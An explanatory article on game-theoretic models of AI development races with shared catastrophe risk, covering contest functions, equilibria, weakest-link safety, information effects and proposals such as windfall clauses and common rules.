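# Models of AI arms races with catastrophe risk: safety as a cost and safety as a constraint

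## What a racing model contains

A model of an AI arms race with catastrophe risk uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the model, two or more rivals, either companies or states, compete to develop the same powerful technology. The technology carries some chance of a disaster that would strike all of them, and a rival can lower that chance only by giving something up, usually speed or strength. Economists and philosophers build these models to work out how much risk of disaster rivals will accept to win, and under what conditions they would accept less.

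People inside the industry describe their position in much the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone.

### From patent races to a shared loss

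Economists modelled races for patents long before anyone modelled races for AI. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) describes a patent race as one in which firms spend money on research to be first to a discovery. The first firm takes the prize, often a patent, and the others get a smaller prize or nothing. In the early models, from around 1980, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depended only on its effort at that moment, not on what it had already learned. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that this is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. Later models allowed some firms to be ahead of others.

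In a patent-race model, the worst outcome for a firm is that it spends its money and a competitor gets the patent. Catastrophe models add an outcome that also harms the winner. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) distinguish their model from the patent-race literature on this basis, because in their model research exposes both firms to a common disaster that would permanently end the profits of both. The firms therefore compete for the prize but share an interest in avoiding the disaster, and most of the distinctive features of catastrophe models come from the conflict between these incentives.

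### Players, prize and expected payoff

Each player chooses a looseness x, meaning how little it restricts the technology it builds. A higher x makes the technology both stronger and more dangerous. Payoffs follow the scale in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Every player gets −1 in a catastrophe, while surviving without the prize is worth 0 and winning is worth π, the player's valuation of winning.

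Nobody knows in advance which outcome will come about, so a player compares choices by their expected payoff: the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. With these values it is

expected payoff = (probability of winning safely × π) − (probability of catastrophe).

A player with π = 1, a 45 per cent chance of winning safely and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe has an expected payoff of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. This player is very eager, since it would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin for the prize or the end of the world. Polborn remarks that almost everyone would refuse that wager. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, held the opposite extreme view. He recalled thinking it better to live under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending mankind, which Polborn translates as π = 0.

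### The contest function

A model also needs a rule that turns the players' strengths into chances of winning. Economists call such a rule a contest function, and the form they use most, according to a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, is the one that Gordon Tullock applied to lobbying and similar struggles over a prize. If x_i is the strength of player i, then

chance that player i wins = x_i^α / (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α).

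The exponent α, called the decisiveness of the contest, determines how much a small advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. Suppose one developer has a strength of 1.1 and its only rival has a strength of 1. At α = 1 the stronger developer wins with probability 1.1 / 2.1, or about 52 per cent. At α = 10 its strength counts as 1.1^10, about 2.59, and it wins with probability 2.59 / 3.59, or about 72 per cent. If it were twice as strong as its rival, the two probabilities would be 67 and 99.9 per cent. Strength hardly matters as α approaches zero, and the strongest developer's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent as α grows without limit.

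In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Jack Hirshleifer (1989) points out that the same formula also covers a milder contest, in which it gives each player's share of a divided prize, such as a market, instead of the probability of winning all of it. He also found that the formula is biased against peace. Only the ratio of efforts counts, so a player who makes no effort wins nothing, however little effort the opponent makes. If neither makes any effort and they split the prize, either can take all of it with the smallest effort, so peace is never stable. Hirshleifer's alternative makes success depend on the difference between efforts, and both sides may then be content to stay at zero. Some of the pressure to compete in a racing model can therefore come from the choice of formula.

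### Nash equilibrium and externality

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. It is the standard prediction in these models because under any other set of choices, at least one player could gain by switching.

In an invented example, two developers each value winning at π = 1, and each can be careful (x = 1) or loose (x = 2). The decisiveness is 2, so a loose developer beats a careful one with probability 4/5. There is no danger unless one or both developers are loose, in which case a catastrophe follows with a fixed probability. The table uses 10 per cent first, then 20 per cent.

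| Choices | Payoffs at a 10% risk | Payoffs at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One loose, one careful | loose 0.62, careful 0.08 | loose 0.44, careful −0.04 |
| Both loose | 0.35 each | 0.20 each |

The figure of 0.62, for instance, is a 90 per cent chance of survival times an 80 per cent chance of winning, minus the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

At a risk of 10 per cent, two careful developers are not in equilibrium, because either can raise its payoff from 0.50 to 0.62 by loosening. The rival then does better to loosen too, which raises its payoff from 0.08 to 0.35. Neither then has reason to switch back, since being careful alone would lower its payoff by 0.27. The only equilibrium is for both to be loose, which leaves each developer worse off than if both had stayed careful.

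At 20 per cent, a developer no longer gains by loosening against a careful rival, since its payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.44. It is now an equilibrium for both developers to be careful. It is also an equilibrium for both to be loose, because a developer with a loose rival faces the danger anyway and would only lower its own chance of winning by being careful. When a game has several equilibria, the best equilibrium is the one with the lowest catastrophe risk, and the predicted risk depends heavily on whether players can be expected to reach it.

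The example also contains an externality, an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser has no reason to count. When one developer loosens at the 10 per cent risk, its own payoff rises by 0.12 and its rival's falls by 0.42. Of the rival's loss, 0.30 is prize that the loosening developer gains. The remaining 0.12 is the rival's exposure to the catastrophe, which benefits nobody. The loosening developer's own exposure is larger, at 0.18, because it had more to lose. The externality is unusual because, unlike a factory that pollutes a river and may feel little of the damage, a developer that causes a catastrophe suffers it in full, along with everyone else, and may still find the risk worth taking.

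### The weakest link

In the invented example, the less careful developer determines the risk to both. Economists had studied that structure, without the race, since Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). The paper is about public goods, such as flood protection, which everyone in a community shares. The usual theory adds up individual contributions and predicts free riding, in which each person holds back and relies on the rest. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the smallest individual contribution determines how much the community gets.

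His illustration, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody. Brooks also reproduces a numerical version from a later textbook. Two islanders can each build at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both build. If both build, each gains 1. A lone builder loses 1, and if nobody builds, both get 0. The game has three equilibria, in which both build, neither builds, or each decides by tossing a coin.

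Hirshleifer was optimistic about such cases because an islander who skimps lowers their own protection along with everyone else's, and so cannot free-ride on the others. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works through this logic for contributions of any size. Each player will match the others' care up to the level they would choose if they alone decided, but will not exceed it. Every common level from zero up to the lowest of these personal limits is an equilibrium. The highest equilibrium is better for everybody than the others, and it is the only outcome if players move one after another, because whoever moves first knows that the next will follow. With identical players, it is also the best level for the group, whatever the group's size.

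Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran a laboratory experiment in which subjects moved in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule.

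Even without rivalry, if players differ, the one with the least to gain from care, relative to its cost, sets the level of safety for everyone. Varian shows that adding players with varying costs makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. Brooks objects that a nervous inhabitant of the island could build a dyke around their own land and ignore the neighbours. This is a fair complaint about Anarchia, but it has little force against a catastrophe that reaches everyone, because nobody can build a private dyke against it.

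A race adds a reward for being the weakest link. An islander who lowers their dyke saves some labour but gains nothing at the neighbour's expense, whereas a developer that loosens its technology takes part of its rival's chance of winning. Polborn argues that this competitive gain greatly weakens Hirshleifer's optimistic conclusion. In the invented case, it does so when the risk is 10 per cent but not when it is 20 per cent. The result depends just as much on decisiveness. With α at 1 instead of 2, the loose developer would win two times in three, and at the 10 per cent risk its payoff would be exactly 0.50, no better than staying careful.

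Racing models differ in whose safety level affects the risk of disaster. In the 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the risk depends only on the winner's safety level, so a loser cannot cause a disaster, however reckless it is.

### The hazard rate

Real choices are rarely a matter of careful or loose. A developer can usually go a little further, and what it needs to know is how much danger the next step adds. Let F(x) be the probability of catastrophe when the loosest player has chosen x, and F′(x) the rate at which that probability rises with x. The hazard rate is

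F′(x) / (1 − F(x)),

the danger of a small further step on the condition that everything up to x has proved safe.

Suppose disaster strikes once looseness passes a critical point, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Each extra unit of looseness then adds one percentage point to the total probability of catastrophe. The hazard rate, however, rises with looseness, because it is conditional on no disaster so far. At x = 20, there is an 80 per cent chance that the critical point lies further on, so the hazard rate is 0.01 / 0.80, or 1.25 per cent per unit. At x = 80, it is 0.01 / 0.20, or 5 per cent, because if a player gets that far unharmed, the critical point must lie in the remaining 20 units.

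Models that run through time apply the same idea to time instead of looseness. In Doraszelski's patent race, the hazard rate is the rate at which a discovery arrives at a given moment if it has not already arrived. Fudenberg and Koh apply it to disaster. At a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the probability of getting through ten years without a disaster is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent.

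### What safety costs, and who sets the limit

The models differ in what a player gives up for safety. In a lost-speed model, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, safety costs no money but slows the developer down. In a restriction model, such as Polborn's main one, imposing limits on the technology does not itself reduce a player's payoff, but the limits make the technology less competitive. In a direct-cost model, safety, or the dangerous activity, reduces the player's own payoff. In a budget-share model, speed and safety draw on one fixed stock of resources, so more of one means less of the other.

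These details can change the outcome. The invented case is a restriction model, and at a 20 per cent risk it is an equilibrium for both developers to be careful. If being careful also lowers each developer's payoff by 0.10, two careful developers get 0.40 each, but either can get 0.44 by loosening, so the safe equilibrium disappears. A penalty for looseness can have the opposite effect. At the 10 per cent risk, a penalty of 0.15 reduces the payoff from loosening against a careful rival from 0.62 to 0.47. This is less than the 0.50 from staying careful, so a safe equilibrium appears where there was none.

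People use the word "constraint" for two things. A developer may limit its own technology, which is a move in the game and lasts only as long as it serves the developer given what the others do. A regulator may also impose a limit, which changes the game by removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the two separately in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with one part on principles for legislation and another on steps that Anthropic has taken on its own.

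The same limit can have very different results depending on whether one developer adopts it alone or a common rule binds every competitor equally. At the 10 per cent risk, a developer that restrains itself while its rival does not ends up with 0.08. A common rule would take the loose option away from both and leave each with 0.50. At 20 per cent, a rule is less necessary because neither developer wants to leave the safe equilibrium once both are there. It may be enough that the rule lets each developer know what to expect of the other, a use that Varian sees for legal standards of care in weakest-link problems.

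## Safety as lost speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe n teams that race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

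Each team's capability, c, is an independent random draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and a maximum μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. At μ = 1, that equals the full gap in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At μ = 10, it is a tenth of that gap, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

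A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Winning is worth e more than losing, and losing is worth 1 − e more than a disaster. Rescaling so that the difference between losing and a disaster is 1 converts enmity into the valuation of winning, π = e / (1 − e). An enmity of 0.5 gives π = 1, an enmity of 0.9 gives π = 9, and an enmity of 1 makes π infinite.

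### Racing in ignorance

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then face the same decision. In a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find s, let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε, which raises its score by ε.

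- **The gain.** The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The probability of that is about ε/μ. The team then gets s, the value of winning with an AI of that safety, instead of (1 − e)s, so it is better off by se. The expected gain is ε·s·e/μ.
- **The loss.** The team's AI is now more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The expected loss is ε/n.

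At the equilibrium level of safety the two are equal, so s·e/μ = 1/n, and

s = μ / (en).

If μ is at least en, the teams take complete precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Safety stays above zero because the gain from overtaking a rival is proportional to s. As precautions fall, winning is more likely to end in disaster and so is worth less.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.250 to 0.238. If it instead raised its safety to 0.6, it would win 40.5 per cent of the time and get 0.243. Yet if both teams took complete precautions, each would get 0.50, twice its equilibrium payoff.

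### What teams learn about capability

Now let each team know its own capability x but not its rivals'. The equilibrium level of safety becomes

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take more care. The two-team example shows where this comes from. If the rival follows the rule s = y/2, where y is its capability, its score is also y/2, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2. A team with capability x and safety s beats that score with probability 2(x − s). At e = 1 its expected payoff is s × 2(x − s), which is highest at s = x/2, the same rule that the rival follows. The winner is the team with the higher capability, which averages 2/3. Its safety therefore averages 1/3, and the probability of disaster is 2/3.

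If everyone's capability is public, what matters is the leader's margin Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Victory would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader takes as much care as it can without making that worthwhile:

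s = Δ / e,

or complete safety if the margin is at least e. With two teams and μ = 1, the margin averages 1/3. At e = 1 the leader's safety averages 1/3 as well, and the probability of disaster is again 2/3.

Knowledge raises the risk from 1/2 to 2/3 in both cases, but for different reasons. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team expects to lose, so it has little reason to worry about a danger that arises only if it wins. In the two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1. Strong teams do not make up for this, because even the strongest possible team chooses 1/2, the level every team would choose if it knew nothing about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A leader with a narrow margin must give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead, and narrow margins are common. In the example, the margin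 is below 1/2 three times in four.

The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but the last two rows contradict the broader claim in the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* that danger increases the more teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity and μ are both low. At high μ, private knowledge is safer. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner emerges only if every team is weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μ^n. When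 all capabilities are public, one rival close behind the leader is enough, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risks are about 1 per cent with private knowledge and 10 per cent with public knowledge.

### When the stronger team can lose

These results lean heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, a team just behind its rival can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete for a new military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Each state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, but now

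chance that state i wins = exp(m·k_i) / [exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)],

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. Here the difference between the two performances counts, and not their ratio. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. If m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

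The effect is easiest to calculate for two states that know they are equally capable. Near a tie, a cut of ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by ε·m/4. The expected gain is ε·s·e·m/4 and the expected loss is ε/2, which are equal when s = 2/(em). As m grows, safety falls towards zero, which is the race to the bottom of the 2013 model. But with e = 0.9, each state chooses a safety level of 0.44 at m = 5, and both take complete precautions at m = 2. A weak state that knows only its own capability responds much less to a fall in decisiveness, because it still expects to lose and so has little to fear from the danger it adds.

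As decisiveness falls, the risk drops faster with public knowledge than with private knowledge. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was less dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that there is no information hazard (harm from the spread of true information) unless the race is highly decisive.

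That conclusion covers a wide range of races. At m = 6, a state that gave up all its precautions against an equally capable and completely careful rival would win 99.8 per cent of the time, so openness can help even when luck plays a small part. The simulation also assumes bitter enemies, since a state with e = 0.9 would be indifferent between letting its rival win safely and taking a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of victory and a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The case for secrecy is weak even for such enemies. At the same values of μ and e, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent with either kind of knowledge, so the advantage that private knowledge has above m = 6 fades as decisiveness grows without limit.

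One part of the 2013 result still holds. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which neither state knows even its own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. This finding has little practical use because, as they remark, real states are likely to have at least some idea of how to build the technology. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and in their model public knowledge is safer in all but the most decisive races.

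### Evidence on position and secrecy

The historical cases in the article are suggestive, but none is a clean test of the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a state taking risks because it wrongly believed it was behind, which credible disclosure might have prevented. The case fits the model awkwardly because the United States built more missiles, whereas the model is about skipping precautions while developing a new technology.

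Their example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and success looked much more certain. The US government sharply increased its funding, and it later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model's prediction, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941. Enmity probably rose together with decisiveness, so their effects cannot be separated in this case.

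*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people react to their position in a race, using the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race.

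Participants who were ahead tended to play more safely, as the 2013 model predicts for a leader with a comfortable margin. Those who fell behind took more risks. When capabilities are public and enmity is not total, the model instead predicts that a wider gap makes the second team more careful too, because its chance of catching up is no longer worth the danger.

The experiment is weak evidence against the model, however. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support either of their preregistered hypotheses. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). A setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, so the players never faced a shared catastrophe. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made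 one. The 2013 model cannot represent that reaction, because its teams choose only once.

### Information as a choice

Emery-Xu and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues, fix in advance what the competitors know. Real developers decide what to reveal, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models one such decision. A laboratory has verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability, and it can warn the public so that others can prepare their defences. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have a lead to lose and are hurt most by this response.

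Suppose that 60 per cent of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that a rival gains by speeding up only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be facing an advanced one. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1. A warning is worth 1 to either kind of laboratory, before the expense of preparing it. In Ding's equilibrium, the rival speeds up after a quarter of all warnings, and advanced laboratories warn two-thirds as often as the others. If a subsidy doubles the value of a warning, laboratories issue twice as many warnings, but the rival speeds up after half of them.

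Warnings can still make everyone safer. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would harm it too, it will warn only when it expects the resulting defences to lower that risk more than a faster rival raises it. Such warnings therefore reduce the risk on average. Ding shows that subsidies can remove this guarantee, because a laboratory may then warn for the reward.

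When rivals can observe and respond to each other's moves over time, information also lets each hold back on the condition that the other does too. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. They find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them. The longer it hides them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond. The 2013 model and its 2023 revision cannot capture this benefit of openness because in both the race ends after a single choice.

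### The remaining assumptions

**There is one winner.** In the 2013 model a single team builds the AI and the others get nothing of their own, whereas Polborn assumes that every player has a product to compete with. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, keep the single winner but divide the prize. Firms pledge in advance to donate a share τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Let d be how bad it is for a firm to see the money donated, on a scale from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as disaster). The firms then behave as if their enmity were

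e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If e = 1, τ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the effective enmity is 2/3. For two firms with μ = 1, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67 to 52 per cent when capabilities are public, and from 50 to 25 per cent when firms have no information. Bova and colleagues also find that firms have most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed it, so no firm need fear being the only one to give money away. Firms can be less sure that the winner will pay, because a firm with that much power might be able to obstruct the courts.

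**Only the winner's safety matters.** This may suit a technology that is dangerous only once complete, but a losing team can also cause a disaster while testing an unfinished version. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average, with a weight of γ on the winner's level and 1 − γ on the loser's. For two teams with no information, in a race that the higher score always wins, the equilibrium becomes

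s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (2e).

If e = 1, μ = 1 and the two teams' safety levels count equally, safety falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A team that gets nothing from a rival's victory does not care whether its own carelessness turns that victory into a disaster, so it counts only half of the danger it adds. With lower enmity, a team that expects to lose has some reason to be careful, because it values the outcome its precautions protect. In the simulations, the risk rises with the loser's share in overall safety. The 2013 model leaves out the losers, so it probably understates the danger.

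**The number of teams is fixed.** The formulas show that adding teams raises the risk in most cases, but no team can decide to stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their model. If states had to pay for development, some might do best not to compete, and most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme. This limit matters most when teams know only their own capability. The danger then comes from weak teams that keep racing with little hope of winning, and these teams are the most likely to drop out if racing is expensive, so the model may overstate the risk.

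**The model assumes that a rival's victory is never worse than disaster.** Armstrong and colleagues mention that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster, which would mean an enmity (e) above 1, but they don't analyse this case. Their no-information formula still works for it. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 2, safety falls to 1/4 and the risk rises to 75 per cent. When capabilities are public, raising enmity above 1 makes no difference. The second team cannot reduce its safety below zero, so a leader with a margin of Δ can always keep a safety level of Δ without falling behind, just as it can at e = 1. The larger danger, which the model leaves out, is that a loser that preferred disaster to a rival's success would have a motive to cause one deliberately.

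## Safety as a restriction that costs nothing to impose

In Polborn's main model, safety makes a player weaker rather than slower. Unlike the losers of the 2013 race, every player has a technology to compete with, and the least restricted technology determines the danger for everyone.

Each of N players (at least two) simultaneously chooses a looseness x between 0 and a ceiling. Polborn calls x "restraint", although a higher x means less restraint. For an atomic bomb, x could be the explosive yield, and for an AI system, it could be how much the system may do independently. A critical level lies somewhere on this scale. If any player reaches it, a catastrophe strikes all of them, and if every player stays below it, there is no catastrophe.

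The critical level is a fixed fact about the technology, but the players know only the probability, F(x), that it lies at or below x. Polborn illustrates this kind of ignorance with an early hydrogen bomb test that had two and a half times the calculated yield. The designers had calculated correctly from the wrong assumption that one isotope of lithium was almost inert. Polborn therefore calls it "pure fantasy" that the Manhattan Project could put the risk of burning up the earth at slightly under three in a million, the limit Compton had set for going ahead.

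The contest function turns each player's looseness into a chance of winning, so the expected payoff of player i is

U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] × (chance that i wins the contest) × π_i − F(x_max),

where x_max is the highest looseness that anyone has chosen. A player's own restrictions appear only in its chance of winning and, if it is the loosest, in the risk. It pays nothing to impose them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a budget-share model instead.

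Some evidence suggests that restrictions weaken a product. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 15.3 per cent of AI chat assistant users named content filtering as a frustration, second only to false answers at 22.4 per cent. But Grok, whose users cared most about light censorship, earned only middling satisfaction, so having few restrictions seems to be a small part of what makes an assistant competitive. Most content filtering also has little to do with preventing catastrophes. The figures support the direction of the trade-off in the model but are little help in estimating its size.

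### The kink at the frontier

A running example illustrates the payoff with two developers who each value winning at π = 0.4. The decisiveness of the contest is α = 1, so each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its looseness. The probability of catastrophe is F(x) = x, up to a ceiling of 0.9. If the looser developer chooses 0.10, the risk is 10 per cent.

Suppose one developer has chosen 0.10. The other has these options, among many.

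| Own looseness | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning the contest | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 33% | 0.020 |
| 0.08 | 10% | 44% | 0.060 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 50% | 0.080 |
| 0.12 | 12% | 55% | 0.072 |
| 0.15 | 15% | 60% | 0.054 |

Up to 0.10, loosening makes the developer stronger without adding risk, because its rival has already put the risk at 10 per cent. Beyond 0.10, the developer is the frontier player, and further loosening adds to the risk. The payoff therefore has a kink at the rival's level. Loosening by another 0.01 raises the payoff by about 0.009 just below that level and lowers it by about 0.003 just above it.

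A player below the frontier can always do better by catching up, unless its π is 0. So if every player has π > 0, they all choose the same looseness in every pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random), even if they care about winning to very different degrees. A developer with π = 0.001 would accept hardly any danger for the sake of the prize, but it still matches its loosest rival because the danger is there whether it does so or not.

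In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) makes a related argument about two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that could perform all human cognitive tasks. A catastrophe would harm both players no matter who deployed first, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting the rival do so. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing.

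Polborn's player below the frontier is in the same position, because the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision to catch up. At the frontier, however, the danger no longer cancels out. A player that goes further than everyone else creates danger that would not otherwise exist, and it bears that danger in full. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, so this danger does little to restrain Tan's players. A real developer resembles Tan's players if its rivals would have gone as far without it, and Polborn's frontier player if they would not.

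### How far the frontier moves

The kink explains why players choose the same level, but not which one. We can find that level by supposing that all players share a looseness of x and one of them loosens by a further 1 per cent.

Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. With two players and α = 1, that is a quarter of a point. Multiplying by π gives the value of the gain, if everyone survives. On the other side, the probability of survival falls by some percentage, ε. With it the player stands to lose 1, the gap between surviving without the prize and a catastrophe, and also the prize it could expect to win, which is worth π/N. Staying put is at least as good as a small step if

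[(N − 1)/N²] × απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x).

If the players value winning differently, π here is the highest valuation among them.

The quantity on the right, ε(x), is the survival elasticity, the percentage fall in the probability of survival when looseness rises by 1 per cent. It equals the hazard rate multiplied by x. In Polborn's example, the probability of survival is 0.600 at a looseness of 100 and 0.588 at 101. This 1 per cent rise in looseness lowers the probability by 0.012, which is 2 per cent of 0.600, so the elasticity is about 2.

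The left side measures the pressure to loosen the safety restriction. For two players it simplifies to απ / (4 + 2π), which stays below α/2 however large the prize, because a bigger prize makes winning more attractive but also gives each player more to lose in a catastrophe. At an elasticity of 2, neither player would have an incentive to loosen the restriction slightly further unless α were above 4, however large the prize.

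The condition is easiest to use when danger rises in a straight line, F(x) = γx, where γ is the danger that each unit of looseness adds. The elasticity is then the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of survival. Writing k for the left side of the condition, the lowest risk at which nobody wants to go further is

risk = k / (1 + k).

Polborn applies this to players who care little about winning, with π = 0.1. Such a player would refuse a risk of catastrophe above 9.1 per cent even if survival guaranteed victory. With two such players and α = 3, k is 0.071 and the risk is 6.7 per cent. At α = 30, k is 0.714 and the risk is 41.7 per cent, and each player has only an even chance of winning if they survive. Each player's expected payoff is then −0.39, whereas certain defeat in a safe world would be worth 0. Both would therefore prefer that defeat to taking part, but neither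 can make the world safe by tightening its own limits.

In the running example, k is 0.4 / 4.8, or 1/12. Both developers choose a looseness of 1/13, which gives a risk of about 7.7 per cent. Each has an expected payoff of 0.108, compared with almost 0.20 if they could both hold their looseness close to zero. A lone developer would win without a contest, so its payoff would be 0.4 × (1 − x) − x. This falls as its looseness, x, rises, so the developer would choose zero, which means the whole 7.7 per cent risk is due to competition.

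That contrast is so sharp partly because looseness in this model only helps a developer beat a rival. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh also pay no direct cost of development, but each earns more as its own technology improves, and both earn more if they advance together. If looseness brought a similar benefit in the first model, even a lone developer might accept some risk.

The risk does not depend on the slope γ. If a breakthrough in safety research halved the danger at every level of looseness, both developers would double their looseness to about 0.154, and the risk would still be 7.7 per cent. This is because the contest function compares the developers by the ratio of their strengths. The outcome could even be worse if the function used the difference between their strengths, as in the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. With the decisiveness of such a contest set at 13, the original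 risk is again 7.7 per cent, but halving the danger would raise both developers' looseness to the ceiling of 0.9 and the risk to 45 per cent. Safer technology can therefore fail to reduce the risk, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the contest function.

### The edge of the safe region

In the running example, any looseness above zero carries some risk. Polborn's general model includes a range of looseness that is completely safe. It also assumes that F′, the rate at which risk rises with looseness, is continuous, so risk increases gradually from zero at the edge of the safe range. A small step past the edge adds almost no danger but still improves a player's chance of winning. Players with any interest in the prize will therefore always go beyond the safe range, even if they know exactly where it ends.

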